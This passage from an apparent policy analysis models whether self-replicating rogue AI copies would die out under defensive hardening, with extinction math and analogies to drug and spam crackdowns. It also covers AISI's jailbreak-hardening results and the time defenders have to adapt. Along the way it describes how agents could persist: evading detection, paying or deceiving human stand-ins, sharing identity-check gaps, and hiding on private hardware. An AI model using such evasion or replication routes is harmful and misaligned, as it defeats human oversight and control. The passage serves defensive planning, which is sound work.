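Task length is a poor measure of how well a rule that customers must appear in person will stop an agent. Going to a post office might take a person an hour, but an agent that could do a month's worth of programming still could not go. Greater skill helps it only indirectly, for example by earning the money to pay a stand-in. The same is true of legal identity requirements. Skill also cannot shorten a 30-day waiting period, although an agent can apply to several providers at once. No value of k describes these obstacles, so the formula does not predict when they will fail.

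D may also differ between steps. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them than on coding. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. AISI found that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, and suggests that it may help less where feedback is late, noisy or absent. An agent installing a copy can see at once whether it runs, but an agent trying to stay unnoticed may not learn that a host is suspicious until the host switches it off. Agents may therefore improve more slowly at persistence than at installation.

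### When rogue copies would die out

The case for a lasting effect depends on how fast copies multiply. Suppose each copy produces an average of b successors a month, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate of d a month. The average copy then lasts 1/d months and leaves b/d successors. If b is below d, each copy leaves fewer than one successor on average, and the population eventually dies out.

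If b is above d, the population can still die out through early bad luck. Call the probability of this q for a population that starts with one copy. Either defenders remove that copy before it replicates, which has probability d/(b + d), or it replicates first, and then both resulting lines have to die out. So:

q = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) × q²

The extinction probability is the smaller of the two solutions, 1 and d/b. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.4, a single copy's line dies out with probability 0.8, and the lines of ten copies all die out with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If hardening halves b to 0.25, extinction becomes certain in both cases.

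| b | d | Average population | One copy's line dies out | Ten copies' lines all die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Doubles every 7 months | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | Halves every 4.6 months | Certain | Certain |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Halves every 2.3 months | Certain | Certain |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | Doubles every 14 months | 0.8 | 0.11 |

Doubling d makes extinction as certain as halving b does, and brings it about sooner. In the last row, hardening halves b, but the copies learn to evade detection well enough to halve d too. Their population then grows more slowly than before, but is as likely to survive as it was before.

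A modest obstacle can halve b. The agent earning $2,500 a month in the earlier payment example could save enough to start 0.39 new copies a month. Losing 15% of its income reduced this to 0.18. If hosts removed 0.3 copies a month, this loss of income would turn a growing population into a shrinking one. For an agent earning $10,000, the same percentage loss would reduce b only from 4.6 to 3.7, and the population would keep growing.

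Even when extinction is certain, it can also take a long time. Starting from 1,000 copies with b = 0.25 and d = 0.4, the average population would take almost four years to fall below one, and the copies would produce about 1,700 more in the meantime. Extinction would not be final if new agents kept escaping or people kept releasing them. With two new arrivals a month, the population would settle at an average of about 13. That is a lasting reduction, but not enough for anyone who thinks a single lineage could be disastrous.

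The model assumes that b and d are constant and the same for every copy, and that copies' fates are independent. The last assumption can be wrong in the defenders' favour, since closing a shared account or wallet could stop many copies at once. Differences between copies are more worrying, because an average removal rate can hide a group that is still growing. Suppose defenders remove copies on rented servers at a rate of 0.475 a month but copies on private hardware at only 0.1. If a fifth of the copies are on private hardware, the average rate is 0.4, which looks sufficient against b = 0.25. But if copies on private hardware mostly produce more copies there, that group will grow by about 16% a month while the rest disappear.

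Rising capability also undoes the result. If b starts at 0.25 and doubles every year as agents improve, it passes 0.4 after about eight months, so hardening has again only delayed growth. To keep the population shrinking, defenders would have to raise d or lower b as fast as agents improved.

Cheaper AI could raise b even if agents became no more skilled. If the cost of running a small copy halved to $900 and the first agent still earned $2,500, that agent could start almost 1.8 new copies a month instead of 0.39. Its income would probably fall too, because its competitors would have the same savings, but a small drop in costs can have a large effect on an agent that barely breaks even.

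### How quickly past crackdowns wore off

In mid-1995, the US government disrupted the supply of ephedrine, a key ingredient of methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell 50%, admissions for treatment fell 35%, and methamphetamine use among people arrested fell 55%. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

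A temporary effect can still be valuable. If the fall in hospital admissions faded steadily over those eighteen months, the crackdown prevented about as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, so even a successful disruption may not reduce some of the harm.

Later restrictions on medicines used to make methamphetamine clearly affected small producers but apparently had little effect on the drug's users. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that state laws on over-the-counter medicines cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a law requiring a prescription for these medicines. They found no evidence that it affected the price of methamphetamine, and concluded that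 use was unlikely to change much because production might move to other states. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* lists several other sharp but temporary falls in drug supply around the world.

Spam recovered about as quickly after two internet carriers cut off McColo in November 2008. McColo was a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several of the largest networks of hijacked computers that sent spam. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds almost at once, but was back to its earlier level by about March 2009. The hijacked computers were still in place and only needed a new controller. FireEye, a security company, kept the operators of one network from regaining control for about two weeks, but stopped because of the expense, and the network was soon sending spam again.

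Drug makers and spammers recovered because they still had customers and much of their business had survived the crackdown. A shrinking population of rogue copies might similarly recover if the survivors found a new host. But if all the copies died out, replication would start again only if another agent escaped or somebody released one. Complete removal is therefore more important here than in an ordinary crackdown.

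### A safeguard that became 40 times harder to break

AISI has measured hardening directly by testing the safeguards meant to stop AI models from answering dangerous requests. For two models released six months apart, it measured how much expert time it took to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards that works across many such requests. The first jailbreak took 10 minutes and used a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, and the expert had to develop a new method. The requests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily.

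A fortyfold increase in expert time within six months is a large gain, and AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer than its expert. But AISI still broke both safeguards, and it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the delay formula gives a delay of about 23 months for a fortyfold increase, which is probably an overestimate. Expert time matters less once somebody automates the work, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

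The 7 hours also measure only the first success. Anyone who learns of a working method can reuse it until the company fixes the weakness. Similarly, a rogue agent that found a gap in a provider's identity check could pass the method on to its copies. How long hardening lasts therefore depends partly on how quickly defenders notice a breach and fix the weakness.

### Using the adaptation buffer

AISI values safeguards because they extend the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can widely use a dangerous capability. A new capability usually appears first in a few expensive models, and their developers can monitor how the models are used. The buffer runs out as other developers catch up and the capability becomes cheap.

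Part of the buffer depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

Cost can lengthen the buffer, since attackers may have to wait until they can afford a capability that already exists. Suppose a task needs $10,000 worth of tokens and attackers can spend $100. They could afford it in a little over four years if the price falls threefold a year, or in two years if it falls tenfold a year. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens and a week-long task billions, so price matters most for the long tasks that replication involves.

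Governments usually take much longer than a few months to put a rule into effect. The Commerce Department proposed its rule on identifying cloud customers three years after the presidential order behind it, and apparently had not finalized it two years after that. The GENIUS Act allows up to eighteen months between becoming law and taking effect. An interim final rule like the one on remote access to chips can apply immediately, but only if officials already have the text and the legal authority. If they start drafting when a dangerous capability appears, a buffer of four to seven months will probably run out before they finish.

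Defenders would therefore have to do much of the work in advance. Governments could draft a light identity check for everyone who rents advanced processors, and decide which test results would bring it into force. Providers could agree on how to share blocked identities, and hosts could practise finding and removing contained copies. Work on household devices needs to start earliest, because manufacturers take years to replace insecure models and many owners never install updates. If nobody does any of this, a delay only postpones the problem.

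### Fixed checks and checks that improve

The delay formula assumes that a check stays as it is while agents improve. Providers can also strengthen a check over time, for example by using newer AI models to examine documents or look for suspicious accounts. If the check's difficulty doubles every E months and agents' horizons double every D months, agents gain 1/D − 1/E doublings on it each month, and the delay becomes:

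delay = log₂(k) / (1/D − 1/E)

For a check that starts four times harder than what agents can manage, with D = 4:

| How often the check's difficulty doubles | Delay |
|---|---|
| Never | 8 months |
| Every 12 months | 12 months |
| Every 8 months | 16 months |
| Every 6 months | 24 months |
| Every 4 months or faster | Agents never catch up |

A check that improves only half as fast as agents still lasts twice as long as a fixed one. Defenders may do better, because they can use the strongest closed models while an agent that runs its own copies may have only open-weight ones. If horizons double every 4.3 months and open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, defenders' models have a horizon about two to three times as long.

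That advantage does not automatically lead to better checks. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks and found almost no relationship. The strength of a safeguard seemed to depend mainly on how much effort the company had put into it. If a compute provider bought a document checker in 2025 and never updated it, the checker would not improve as newer AI models did.

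Some fixed checks should still last. Comparing a document with an official registry stays effective as image generators improve, while automatic tests for fakes get weaker. In-person checks and waiting periods also keep their value, except against agents that can pay or deceive human helpers. Providers could rely on these checks and focus regular updates on those that depend on out-thinking the agent. At a doubling time of around four months, agents' horizons would grow about eightfold between annual reviews of those checks.
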